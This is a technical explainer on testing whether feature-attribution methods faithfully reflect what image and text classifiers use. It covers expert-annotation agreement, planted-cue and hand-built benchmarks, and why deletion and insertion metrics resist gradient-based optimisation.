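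| Wikipedia passages with questions (BoolQ) | 3 crowd workers | 21 minutes | $1.50 a text | 0.62 |
| Reports of clinical trials | 1 medical professional | 31 minutes | About $13 a text | Not measured |

Marking 125 trial reports took about 65 hours and cost roughly $1,600. Marking a trial report cost about 18 times as much per person as marking a film review. The crowd workers were cheap partly because DeYoung and colleagues underestimated how long the task would take, and they say the low effective pay was unintended.

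The agreement figures for film reviews and BoolQ are probably slightly too high, because DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own choice. They considered one set of marks enough for the trial reports because the annotators were experts, but the disagreement among the radiologists suggests that this was optimistic.

Annotators may also mark enough evidence to justify the label and then stop. In ERASER's validation data, the original marks covered 7.5% of the words in film reviews. When DeYoung and colleagues asked annotators to mark all the evidence in a subset of reviews, the marks covered 19.1%. For trial reports, the figures were 1.4% and 4.5%. An attribution that highlights a second, equally good passage loses precision if the annotator stopped after the first.

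This work is modest compared with the thousands of training runs in the original ROAR study, and testers can reuse the same marks for every model and attribution method. But many data sets have no such marks. *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* used tissue images with a label for the whole picture but no regions marked by pathologists, so the researchers could show Grad-CAM heatmaps but couldn't calculate an IoU.

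### When the model uses something else

Experts mark the features that should matter, but a model may rely on others. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre, where the cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of each image. More of the cancer centre's patients have cancer, so a model can predict cancer from the timestamp. If it does, a faithful heatmap has an intersection over union (IoU) of 0 with the tumour, while an unfaithful heatmap that outlines the tumour perfectly has an IoU of 1.

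This problem appears in ERASER's results. For attributions that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with the human marks by calculating precision and recall at each possible cut-off and taking the area under the resulting curve. On five of the seven data sets, including the film reviews, attention agreed with the human marks better than LIME did but was less comprehensive. On the other two, LIME did better on both measures. On the trial reports, attention had an agreement score of 0.506 against LIME's 0.014, yet removing the words attention ranked highest had almost no effect on the model.

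DeYoung and colleagues also tested models that select some of the words and pass only those to a second network, which makes the prediction. One such model never saw human marks during training. On the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, it had a classification score of 0.903 out of 1, but its selected words had a token F1 of only 0.379 with the words people had marked. The second network saw no other words, so the low agreement is poor evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. (The selecting network did read the whole text, so its choice of words could itself have carried information about the answer.)

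Agreement with experts can reasonably count as evidence of faithfulness when a separate test shows that the model uses what the expert uses. If erasing a lesion from an X-ray removes the model's diagnosis, and altering the rest of the image hardly affects it, an attribution that ignores the lesion is probably wrong. Expert outlines help by showing the tester which region to erase. But the evidence that the model uses the lesion comes from an occlusion test, which has all the problems with baselines described earlier. The test also confirms only that the region matters, not that every pixel inside the outline does.

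Agreement with experts may also indicate whether a heatmap will help someone do a task. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM heatmaps had a mean IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines and a hit rate of 0.91. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without the heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading took about 25% less time. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same images again, because the heatmaps always came second. A heatmap that points to a tumour can also help a radiologist even if the classifier didn't rely on that tumour.

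In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps, all for chest X-rays that the model had classified correctly. They gave the maps an average plausibility rating of 4.39 out of 5, and 95% of the maps at least partly matched the expected region. In 9% of the maps, the reviewers noticed attention to visible artefacts. Those maps would lower an agreement score, but they may be the most important ones for a developer to see. Removing the artefact and rerunning the model would help establish whether the model depended on it.

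### Making one cue the only useful one

Zhou and colleagues avoid the need for experts by changing the training data so that only one cue can predict the label.

1. They take photographs of two bird species and assign new labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures predicts the label.
2. They alter part of each picture that has the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the other pictures unchanged.
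3. They train a classifier on the result and measure its accuracy on new pictures.

A classifier that ignores the alteration will be right half the time on average. With 200 test pictures for each pair of species, its chance of reaching 95% accuracy would be about $10^{-44}$. A classifier that reaches 95% must therefore be using the alteration.

Scrambling the labels is essential because otherwise the model can still use the original features to predict them. In an earlier data set by Adebayo and colleagues, the background perfectly predicted whether the animal was a dog or a bird, and they concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on this data, it did well given either the background or the animal alone, so that conclusion was wrong.

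To grade an attribution with scores $s_i$, Zhou and colleagues calculate the share that falls in the region $F$ where the alteration appears or could have appeared:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}.$$

The region is the same for pictures without a watermark, because the classifier can use an empty corner as evidence for the negative label. If the classifier depends only on the alteration, the share should be close to 100%.

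Researchers trained 100 classifiers on images with five kinds of alteration: blur, pixel noise, a watermark, and changes of brightness or hue. Of these classifiers, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods tested on them (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution on the altered regions. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best, with an average of 69%. The altered regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%.

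The attribution methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, but people need attributions most for cues they would otherwise overlook.

The 69% may understate how faithful SHAP was. Zhou and colleagues count every score outside the altered region as a mistake, but a model may need the surrounding pixels to recognise the alteration, even though they don't predict the label by themselves. For example, to tell whether someone has brightened a patch of sky, it helps to compare it with the sky around it. This is less of a problem for watermarks, because a model can recognise them from their shape.

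In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, so that with $r$ above 0.5 the bird itself carried some information. The altered region should then receive less than 100% of the attribution, and its correct share depends on how importance is defined. They use the Shapley value, applied to accuracy. With $r = 0.8$, a near-perfect classifier has an accuracy of about 1 with the alteration, at most 0.8 with only the bird, and 0.5 with neither. The alteration raises accuracy by 0.5 if it is added before the bird and by at least 0.2 if it is added after, an average of at least 0.35. The total gain is 0.5, so the altered region should receive at least 70% of the attribution. As $r$ changed, SHAP followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for the other alterations, even though it is meant to estimate Shapley values.

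### An article that decides the label

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They labelled the reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier was over 97% accurate, which was possible only if it used the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight, so attention was hardly better than random at identifying them.

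In a harder version of the test, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. The articles in the other half were decoys, set to "a" or "the" at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, and the decoys received 12.6%. Each group made up about 4% of the words.

DeYoung and colleagues suggest that attention probably has a poor record because a language model mixes information from neighbouring words before it calculates the attention weights. The weight on "beer" may therefore reflect the article before it, so a high weight doesn't show that "beer" itself mattered.

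Models that select words before classifying them did much better on the simpler version, where they picked almost as many articles as the word limit allowed. With decoys, they still selected almost only articles, but often the wrong ones. A reader of such an explanation could correctly conclude that articles mattered but be wrong about which ones.

### Setting the network's weights by hand

Altering the data guarantees that a successful model uses the planted cue, but the model may use only part of it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images where objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre. A test that expected the attribution to cover both would have penalised a faithful attribution. The measure that Zhou and colleagues use for images largely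 avoids this problem, because the scores must stay inside the altered region but need not fill it.

Zhang and colleagues remove the uncertainty by setting the weights themselves. Their images contain patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network has to name the colour with the most pixels. It detects each colour, counts the pixels and converts the counts into probabilities. For a target colour $(R, G, B)$ and a pixel $(r, g, b)$, the detector is

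$$C(r,g,b) = \max\big(0,\; I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big),$$

where each $I$ is 1 if the value matches exactly and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only when all three values match. The version they describe has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, so it has the structure of an ordinary, if small, image network.

The correct attribution follows from the design. Pixels of the colour being explained count in its favour, pixels of the other patch colours count against it, and the background is irrelevant. Every pixel in a patch is meant to matter equally. Each pixel adds the same amount to its colour's count whatever else is in the image, so its importance for that count is the same whether it is measured by removing the pixel alone, adding it alone, or averaging its effect over all orders of adding pixels. The three-feature model has no such agreed answer because it contains duplicates. A hand-built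 network therefore supplies a ground truth only if it is designed so that different definitions of importance give the same answer.

Zhang and colleagues compare each attribution with this answer using a version of F1 for continuous scores, and require a score of at least 0.5 to pass. A method that fails can't be faithful for every network of this type, though a method that passes may still fail on another network.

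| Attribution method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | Passes if plus and minus signs are ignored, but fails on positive or negative evidence separately |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on how a separate program divides the image into regions |
| Integrated gradients and occlusion | Pass with the true background colour as the baseline, but fail with black |
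| Grad-CAM and two methods that use masks | Pass on positive evidence, the only kind they are designed to show |

The background colour was (20, 20, 20) on a scale from 0 to 255, which most people would find hard to distinguish from black. Background pixels differ slightly from a black baseline, so they can receive scores even though the network ignores them. Using the true background colour as the baseline prevents this.

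Zhang and colleagues also used the known answer to check the occlusion tests. They ranked the attribution methods by F1 and by each occlusion test, then calculated the correlation between the F1 ranking and each of the others. They did this for the network as described and for a second version that gives erratic outputs when the input contains an unfamiliar colour, as a trained network might.

| Occlusion test | Correlation, ordinary version | Correlation, erratic version |
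|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On the erratic version, the insertion ranking was essentially unrelated to the correct one. This is direct evidence for the out-of-distribution objection, which is hard to establish on ordinary networks because nobody knows the correct ranking. Even on the ordinary version, no test reproduced the correct ranking perfectly. Part of the reason may be that F1 is higher when all relevant pixels have equal scores, whereas insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixels' scores.

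### Mosaics of sentences

In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) test ordinary trained models without deciding which words the models should use. They join several sentences into a mosaic, half from the class being explained and half from other classes, using only sentences that the model classifies correctly on their own. If the class being explained is "positive", the evidence for it should then lie in the positive sentences.

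This approach handles spurious cues better than expert marks do. Mariotti and colleagues adapted it from mosaics of photographs. If a classifier recognises wolves by snow, its evidence for "wolf" in a mosaic of wolves and huskies should be in the wolf pictures. An attribution that highlights the snow there gets full credit, whereas it would get none if it were compared with outlines of the animals.

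The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution that has the right sign in the right sentence:

$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{T^{+} + O^{-}}{T^{+} + T^{-} + O^{+} + O^{-}}.$$

Here $T^{+}$ and $T^{-}$ are the total sizes of the positive and negative scores in the target sentences, and $O^{+}$ and $O^{-}$ are the totals for the other sentences, all divided by sentence length. Mariotti and colleagues print the negative totals with minus signs, but the score is a proportion only if they are treated as positive. If the target sentence has positive and negative totals of 0.6 and 0.1, and the other sentence has 0.1 and 0.4, the score is 1.0/1.2, or 0.83. Random attributions score about 0.5.

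They tested six methods on three versions of DistilBERT, a small language model.

| Method | SST-2 (short film-review sentences) | IMDB (longer film reviews) | Emotion (tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| The other four | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

The other four were the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP. The plain gradient may have done poorly partly because the researchers got one score per word by averaging the gradient over all the numbers that represent the word, so positive and negative slopes could cancel. Gradient SHAP's poor result is more surprising, since it samples gradients between a baseline and the input, much as integrated gradients does. Its added noise or different baseline might explain the gap, but the scores alone don't establish the cause.

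As a check, Mariotti and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model with random weights. The average score was 0.51, compared with 0.91 for the trained model, so the high scores depend on what the model has learned.

The test is coarse because it doesn't check which words inside a sentence mattered. An attribution that gave all its positive scores to the word "the" in the target sentences would still score well. Mariotti and colleagues also note that a broadly positive review may contain criticism, so a sentence counted as positive can contain real evidence for the negative class. Another problem is that joining unrelated sentences produces text unlike the model's training data. When the researchers repeated one sentence several times in a mosaic, its words kept nearly the same ranking in every position. This shows that position has little effect, but not that the model treats each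 sentence in a mixture of positive and negative ones as it would treat that sentence alone.

### Does success on a built task carry over?

When researchers construct a task, they know at least part of the answer without relying on an annotator's opinion, so they can measure an attribution method's mistakes. But the method may behave differently on ordinary models.

AttributionLab provides the most complete ground truth, but its network is the least like an ordinary one. Its colour detector responds to one exact shade and ignores the shades next to it, while trained classifiers usually respond more gradually. This matters for gradient-based methods, which depend on how the output changes between one colour and another. Zhang and colleagues also show a similar sensitivity in a network trained on ImageNet, where changing the baseline leads integrated gradients to highlight different objects.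 Without a known answer, though, there is no way to tell from the pictures which baseline was right. They present their setup as a sanity check and acknowledge that it doesn't fully resemble a trained network.

The constructed tests don't fully agree with one another either. In AttributionLab, integrated gradients failed because of a slight error in the baseline. In TextFocus, it did well with all five special tokens that Mariotti and colleagues tried as baselines. Both results can be correct, because AttributionLab uses images and TextFocus uses text, and finding the right sentence is easier than finding the right pixels. But neither result justifies a general claim that integrated gradients is faithful.

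The finding that attributions represent absence poorly has better support, because it appears in two quite different settings. Zhou and colleagues saw it with watermarks, and Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar asymmetry in GPT-2 Small. They scored internal features instead of words, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a language model's internal numbers into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They made 100 pairs of sentences by either adding a clause that expresses sentiment or deleting the one word that does, then checked whether the attributions singled out the components whose activity had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attributions scored 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions.

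Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that attribution methods agreed with one another much more than with the measured effects of changing the components. But the attributions explained a small classifier trained on GPT-2's internal features, while the effects were measured on GPT-2's own preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". Some of the disagreement may come from that mismatch rather than from unfaithful attributions.

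Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing a real model, developers train models that are guaranteed to use a known cue and check that the chosen attribution method finds it. Developers can use their own type of data and network, so the result is more likely to apply to their real model than one from a hand-built colour counter. The test requires extra training, and the choice of cue matters because a method that finds a watermark may still miss a change of hue.

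## Why can an attribution score not simply be improved by gradient descent?

If an attribution does badly on a test, a developer could try adjusting its scores until the result improves. Neural networks learn in a similar way, through gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each adjustable number would affect a measure of error, moves every number a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. To adjust attribution scores this way, gradient descent needs the slope of the test result with respect to those scores. (Gradient heatmaps use a different slope, that of the target score with respect to the pixels.) For deletion, insertion and several other common tests, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction in which to move the scores.

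### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

The deletion test uses the attribution scores only to rank the features. Suppose the scores for the three-feature model are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.19, and an optimiser gradually raises the score of feature 3.

| Attribution | Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.190 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.467 | 0.833 |
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.199 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.467 | 0.833 |
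| 0.50, 0.20, 0.201 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.633 | 0.867 |
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.490 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.633 | 0.867 |

The deletion score stays at 0.467 until feature 3 overtakes feature 2, then jumps to 0.633 and stays there. At exactly 0.20 the two features tie, so the score depends on how the program breaks ties, and the slope is undefined.

On this model, the order 1, 2, 3 has the best possible deletion score and 1, 3, 2 has the worst, but the gradient is zero at both, so gradient descent would stop at either one. Estimating the slope by changing a feature's score and measuring the effect doesn't help either. If feature 3's score starts at 0.19, raising it by 0.005 gives a slope of 0, raising it by 0.02 gives 8.3, and raising it by 0.2 gives 0.83. The estimate depends more on the size of the step than on the model.

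Access to the network's internal calculations doesn't solve the problem. Schinagl and colleagues write each step of the test with a mask $M^{(k)}$, which is 1 for the top $k$ features and 0 for the rest. If $x^{(k)}$ is the altered input at step $k$, the chain rule gives the slope of the deletion score with respect to the attribution score $\phi_j$ as

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Deletion}}{\partial \phi_j} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\partial f(x^{(k)})}{\partial M_i^{(k)}}\cdot\frac{\partial M_i^{(k)}}{\partial \phi_j}.$$

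A neural network can supply the first factor. The second is zero wherever no scores are tied, because a small change in a score does not change any mask, so the whole sum is zero.

Sorting alone doesn't cause this. Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, distinguish the sorted values from the ranks. If feature 3's score rises from 0.190 to 0.195, the last value in the sorted list rises by the same 0.005, so sorted values have a usable slope almost everywhere. But feature 3 is still in third place, and the deletion test needs the places. The formula in *LapSum* (2025) makes the reason plain. Adapted to count from the highest score down, it is

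$$\text{rank}_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} H(\phi_j - \phi_i),$$

where $H$ is 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one. Each term is a flat step, and so is any sum of them.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are flatter still, because they do not depend on the order within the selected set. With two features selected, the same change in the table makes comprehensiveness fall from 0.6 to 0.1, but swapping features 1 and 2 would have no effect. Zhou and Shah (2022) point out in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that a measure that depends only on the order of $d$ features can take at most $d!$ values.

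### Measures that have a usable gradient

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight faithfulness measures in common terms, which helps to show how they differ. In deletion-style tests such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the attribution determines which altered inputs the model is given. In infidelity and faithfulness correlation, the tester chooses the altered inputs independently of the attribution, and the attribution scores are used only to predict the model's response. A small change in a score therefore changes the prediction only slightly.

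Infidelity is the simplest case. Let $I$ be a random change to the input and $\Delta_I = f(x) - f(x-I)$ the resulting drop in the target score. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \phi^\top\,\mathbb{E}[II^\top]\,\phi \;-\; 2\,\phi^\top\,\mathbb{E}[I\Delta_I] \;+\; \mathbb{E}[\Delta_I^2].$$

This is a bowl-shaped quadratic function of the attribution, with gradient $2(\mathbb{E}[II^\top]\phi - \mathbb{E}[I\Delta_I])$. If all eight sets of hidden features are equally likely, the gradient at the attribution in the first row of the table is $(0.345, 0.195, 0.29)$. Gradient descent would therefore lower all three scores, feature 1's the most.

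It is also possible to skip the descent and calculate the bottom of the bowl. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, derived the best attribution, and Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, give it in the form that follows from setting the gradient to zero:

$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[II^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[I\Delta_I].$$

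In the three-feature model, $I$ has a 1 for each hidden feature and a 0 for each of the others. Half of the eight sets contain any given feature and a quarter contain any given pair, which supplies the entries of the matrix. For the right-hand side, the four sets that contain feature 1 cause drops of 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to 1.4. Dividing by eight gives 0.175, and feature 2 has the same value. The four sets that contain feature 3 cause drops of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, which gives 0.125. The equations are therefore

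$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.5&0.25\\0.25&0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\phi_1\\\phi_2\\\phi_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.175\\0.175\\0.125\end{pmatrix},$$

and the solution is 0.225, 0.225 and 0.025. Its infidelity is 0.028, compared with 0.045 for the Shapley values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

The best attribution gives feature 3 a score of only 0.025, even though removing that feature always lowers the target score by exactly 0.1, whatever else is present. The cause is the redundancy between features 1 and 2. An ordinary straight-line fit to the eight drops would have slopes of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 and a constant of −0.15. Infidelity doesn't allow a constant, so the best fit instead subtracts 0.075 from each slope, including feature 3's, which was already correct.

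### Why the formula does not settle the matter

The expectation $\mathbb{E}[I\Delta_I]$ takes one model run for every altered input, so for a real image a tester has to sample.

Optimising on a small sample can make an attribution look more faithful than it is. Suppose a tester of the three-feature model draws only two sets, features 1 and 2 and features 1 and 3, which cause drops of 0.6 and 0.1. The attribution 0, 0.6 and 0.1 predicts both drops perfectly, so its infidelity is zero on the sample, but it is 0.09 over all eight sets. Similarly, for an image with 196 patches, some attribution will always fit 100 suitably varied perturbations exactly. Testers therefore need to measure infidelity on fresh perturbations after optimising it.

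The sampled matrix also has no inverse when there are fewer perturbations than features. Yeh and colleagues suggest adding a small number to each diagonal entry, or using a pseudo-inverse, a substitute that exists for every matrix, and report that this works well in their experiments. Wang and colleagues used a similar formula to explain networks that process graphs, and their calculation became numerically unstable because some of the matrix's eigenvalues were almost zero. They stabilised it by discarding the directions that correspond to those eigenvalues. Even with enough perturbations, the matrix can be unwieldy, because scoring each of the 50,176 pixels in a standard ImageNet picture separately requires 2.5 billion entries.

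When several attributions fit the perturbations equally well, such repairs can determine which one is chosen. If a tester only hides all three features at once, any attribution whose scores add up to 0.7 has an infidelity of zero. The pseudo-inverse picks the one with the smallest sum of squared scores, which gives each feature about 0.233 even though nothing in the model supports an equal split.

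Even when the inverse exists, the optimal scores depend on the choice of perturbations. Hiding only single features gives an optimum of 0, 0 and 0.1, and hiding only pairs gives 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2, the same scores that sensitivity-n required for sets of those sizes. Both optima have zero infidelity on their own perturbations, but neither matches the optimum for all eight sets. Yeh and colleagues prove that the optimum is the plain gradient for tiny changes to one feature at a time, and single-feature occlusion for hiding one feature at a time. They also prove that a particular weighting of the sets gives the Shapley values, provided that the scores must add up to the full drop.

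Their experiments also show that the result depends on the choice of perturbations. They argued that removing scattered pixels destroys little information, because the neighbouring pixels remain, so they removed square patches instead. On handwritten digits, the attribution optimised for square patches had an infidelity of 0.46, against 1.20 for SHAP. But SHAP had the lowest infidelity when they measured it with the perturbations that correspond to SHAP. Optimising infidelity therefore turns a disagreement about attribution methods into one about which perturbations to use, which is at least easier to see.

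### Correlation and expert masks

The same reasoning applies to the other measures.

| Measure | What the attribution scores do | Gradient with respect to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, insertion, AOPC | Set the order of the features | Zero, with jumps at ties |
| Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Select the top features | Zero, with jumps when the selection changes |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | Supply ranks to compare with the ranks of the drops | Zero, with jumps at ties |
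| Overlap with an expert's mask | Fall above or below a cut-off | Zero, with jumps at the cut-off |
| Pearson correlation | Predict the drops, up to scale | Usable, unless every prediction is the same |
| Infidelity | Predict the size of each drop | Usable, with a formula for the optimum |

Yeh and colleagues chose squared error partly because correlation is harder to optimise. Correlation also has no single best attribution, because it ignores scale. Over all eight sets in the three-feature model, the Shapley values have the highest possible correlation, 0.824, while the attribution with the lowest infidelity has a correlation of 0.814. Optimising two measures can therefore lead to different attributions even when both have usable gradients.

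In the lesion example from the previous section, the intersection over union between the attribution and the expert's mask was 8/24. Raising the score of another lesion patch does not change this overlap until the score passes the cut-off, when the overlap jumps to 9/24. A developer can avoid the cut-off by measuring the share of the total attribution that lies inside the mask, which changes smoothly. But neither measure includes the model's output, so optimising either one would train the attribution method to cover lesions whether or not the model uses them.

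A smooth measure can also have a useless optimum. The expected result of soft sufficiency, Zhao and Aletras's partial-hiding test, has a gradient, but without a limit on how much of the input the attribution keeps, the optimiser can set every score to 1 and keep all of it.

### Which numbers the optimiser may change

Whether a zero gradient is a serious obstacle depends on what the developer wants to optimise, which could be one attribution for one input, a separate network that produces attributions, or the model being explained.

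The only adjustable numbers in a single attribution are its scores, and the developer can search for a good feature order without a gradient. Zhou and Shah do this with beam search for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. An incomplete order can be evaluated during the search because each term in those measures depends only on the features ranked so far. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations (2021)* also covers searches for a single input, under a limited compute budget. Some order-based measures don't need a search. Zhou and Shah note that single-feature occlusion gets a perfect result by definition if the measure is the rank correlation between the scores and the drops in the model's output from removing each feature alone.

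Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, make the problem smaller by mixing existing attributions and optimising only the weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. Minimising infidelity is then a convex problem, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. In the three-feature model, two-thirds of "drop when removed alone" and one-third of "rise when added alone" give 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. This mixture has an infidelity of 0.03, compared with 0.09 and 0.27 for the two attributions separately. Decker and colleagues also bound how far weights chosen from $m$ sampled perturbations can fall short of the best ones. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

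All this work has to be repeated for each input. An explainer, a separate network trained to output attributions for a fixed model, avoids the repetition, but training it means adjusting its weights, often millions of them. The same weights produce the attributions for every input, so a developer can't just rearrange the features of one image. Training has to pass the gradient of the test result back through the attribution scores to the weights, and if that gradient is zero, the weights never change. Guo and colleagues therefore include a correlation in their training objective, which works if it is a Pearson correlation. Møller and colleagues train on deletion and insertion, so they have to replace the selection of top features with a relaxation, a smooth substitute with a usable gradient.

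For a fixed order of features, the deletion score is an average of the explained model's outputs, so it does have an ordinary gradient with respect to the model's weights. If the attribution comes from the model's gradient, training also involves second derivatives. A developer could lower the score by training the model to give lower outputs on the altered inputs, without changing the attribution.

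In the three-feature model, removing the redundancy between features 1 and 2 leaves the Shapley values unchanged but reduces their infidelity to zero. Yeh and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training, which prepares a model for inputs designed to mislead it, made gradient attributions more faithful by their measure. They note that this requires permission to modify the model. The resulting attributions also explain the modified model, so they don't show why the original model rejected a loan application.

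## How do recent methods optimise the scores anyway?

Sorting the features blocks the gradient of the deletion and insertion scores, so gradient descent can't improve them directly. Some methods instead search for a good order by trial and error, one image at a time. Others replace the sorting with a smooth approximation and train an explainer on that. Both kinds now score well on the tests they optimise.

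### Searching for a good order on each image

In *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025) asked why researchers use insertion and deletion tests to judge attributions but not to produce them. Their method, Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), ranks the patches of an image by greedy search, trying several candidates at each step and keeping the best one.

1. Start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the patch that raises the target score most. Repeat until the score reaches 90% of its original value. These patches take the top places in the ranking.
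2. Start again from a black image and fill the remaining places from the bottom up. At each step, add the patch that leaves the target score lowest.

The second stage works from the bottom up because removing one patch of an important object may change nothing while the rest of the object is visible. In the three-feature model, a search that always removed the feature with the largest immediate effect would remove feature 3 first and produce the order 3, 1, 2, with a deletion score of 0.600. In a search that starts from the empty input, feature 3 raises the score least, so it goes last. This gives the order 1, 2, 3, which has the best possible deletion score, 0.467.

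However, MDA runs the insertion stage first, and on this model that stage determines the whole order. Adding feature 1 brings the score to 0.8, just short of 0.81 (90% of 0.9). The search then adds feature 3, which brings the score to 0.9 and leaves feature 2 for last. The resulting order (1, 3, 2) is the best for insertion but the worst for deletion.

Results were similar on 5,000 real images from ImageNet. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides each image into 196 patches, MDA had an insertion score of 0.856, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.761. But its deletion score was 0.232, slightly worse than the 0.218 of Bi-Attn, the attention-based method that supplies MDA's starting order. Walker and colleagues attribute this to prioritising insertion.

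After ordering the patches, MDA chooses the sizes of their attribution scores to suit magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS), a version of the two tests that also compares the scores with the changes in the model's output. For example, if the top ten patches restore 60% of the target score, they should hold about 60% of the total attribution. MDA averages the insertion curve with the deletion curve turned upside down. To preserve the order, it smooths this average so that no patch has a larger rise than an earlier one. It then gives each patch the rise at its step as its score.

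With 196 patches, trying every remaining patch at every step would take 19,306 model runs. MDA uses the starting order to limit the search to 28 candidates per step. In a sample of 100 images, the first stage needed 48 patches on average, for a total of about 5,100 runs. Computing one map took 13.3 seconds for ViT-B/16 and 1.1 seconds for ViT-B/32, which has only 49 patches.

### Replacing the sort with a soft one

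Schinagl and colleagues train an explainer so that it doesn't have to search each image. Their method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), replaces the ranking with one in which a feature can occupy several places at once. For $N$ features, it sets up $N$ evenly spaced target values, from $p_1 = 1$ for first place down to $p_N = 1/N$ for last place. It then compares every attribution score $\phi_i$ with every target value:

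$$L_{ij} = -(\phi_i - p_j)^2.$$

An entry close to zero means that feature $i$ fits place $j$ well. The next step adds random noise $G_{ij}$ and divides by a temperature $\tau$, which controls how soft the ranking is:

$$\tilde L_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij} + G_{ij}}{\tau}.$$

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution. The noise sometimes ranks features differently than their scores alone would, so training tries different orders. Ra-NEM, the next method, uses the property that makes this distribution suitable for random rankings.

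The Sinkhorn procedure turns these numbers into a soft ranking. It exponentiates every entry to make it positive, then repeatedly divides each row by its sum and each column by its sum. The rows and columns soon all add up to 1. AHA repeats the two divisions 30 times. The result is a matrix $P$, where $P_{ij}$ is the share of feature $i$ in place $j$. An ordinary ranking is the special case where every entry is 0 or 1.

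The next table shows $P$ for three scores from the previous section, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.19, with a temperature of 0.1 and no noise.

| | Share in first place | Share in second place | Share in third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (score 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Feature 2 (score 0.20) | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Feature 3 (score 0.19) | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

To select the top $k$ features, AHA adds up each feature's shares in the first $k$ places:

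$$m_i^{(k)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}.$$

With $k = 1$, the deletion test therefore hides 71% of feature 1, 15% of feature 2 and 14% of feature 3. With $k = 2$, it hides 96%, 53% and 51%. In a photograph, the program partly hides a feature by blending its original pixels with the baseline in these proportions.

The blending restores the gradient. If the three-feature model responds to a partly hidden feature as though it were absent with probability equal to the fraction hidden, the soft deletion score is 0.522. Raising feature 3's score from 0.19 to 0.21, just past feature 2's, increases the soft score to 0.526, whereas the ordinary deletion score would jump from 0.467 to 0.633. Gradient descent on the soft score would push feature 3's score back down, which is the right direction for deletion. The soft score is an approximation, which becomes more accurate as the scores move further apart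 or the temperature falls. Computing it also requires running the model on partly hidden inputs that the real test never uses.

AHA trains the explainer to lower the soft deletion score and raise the soft insertion score, with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{Deletion}_{\text{soft}} - \text{Insertion}_{\text{soft}}.$$

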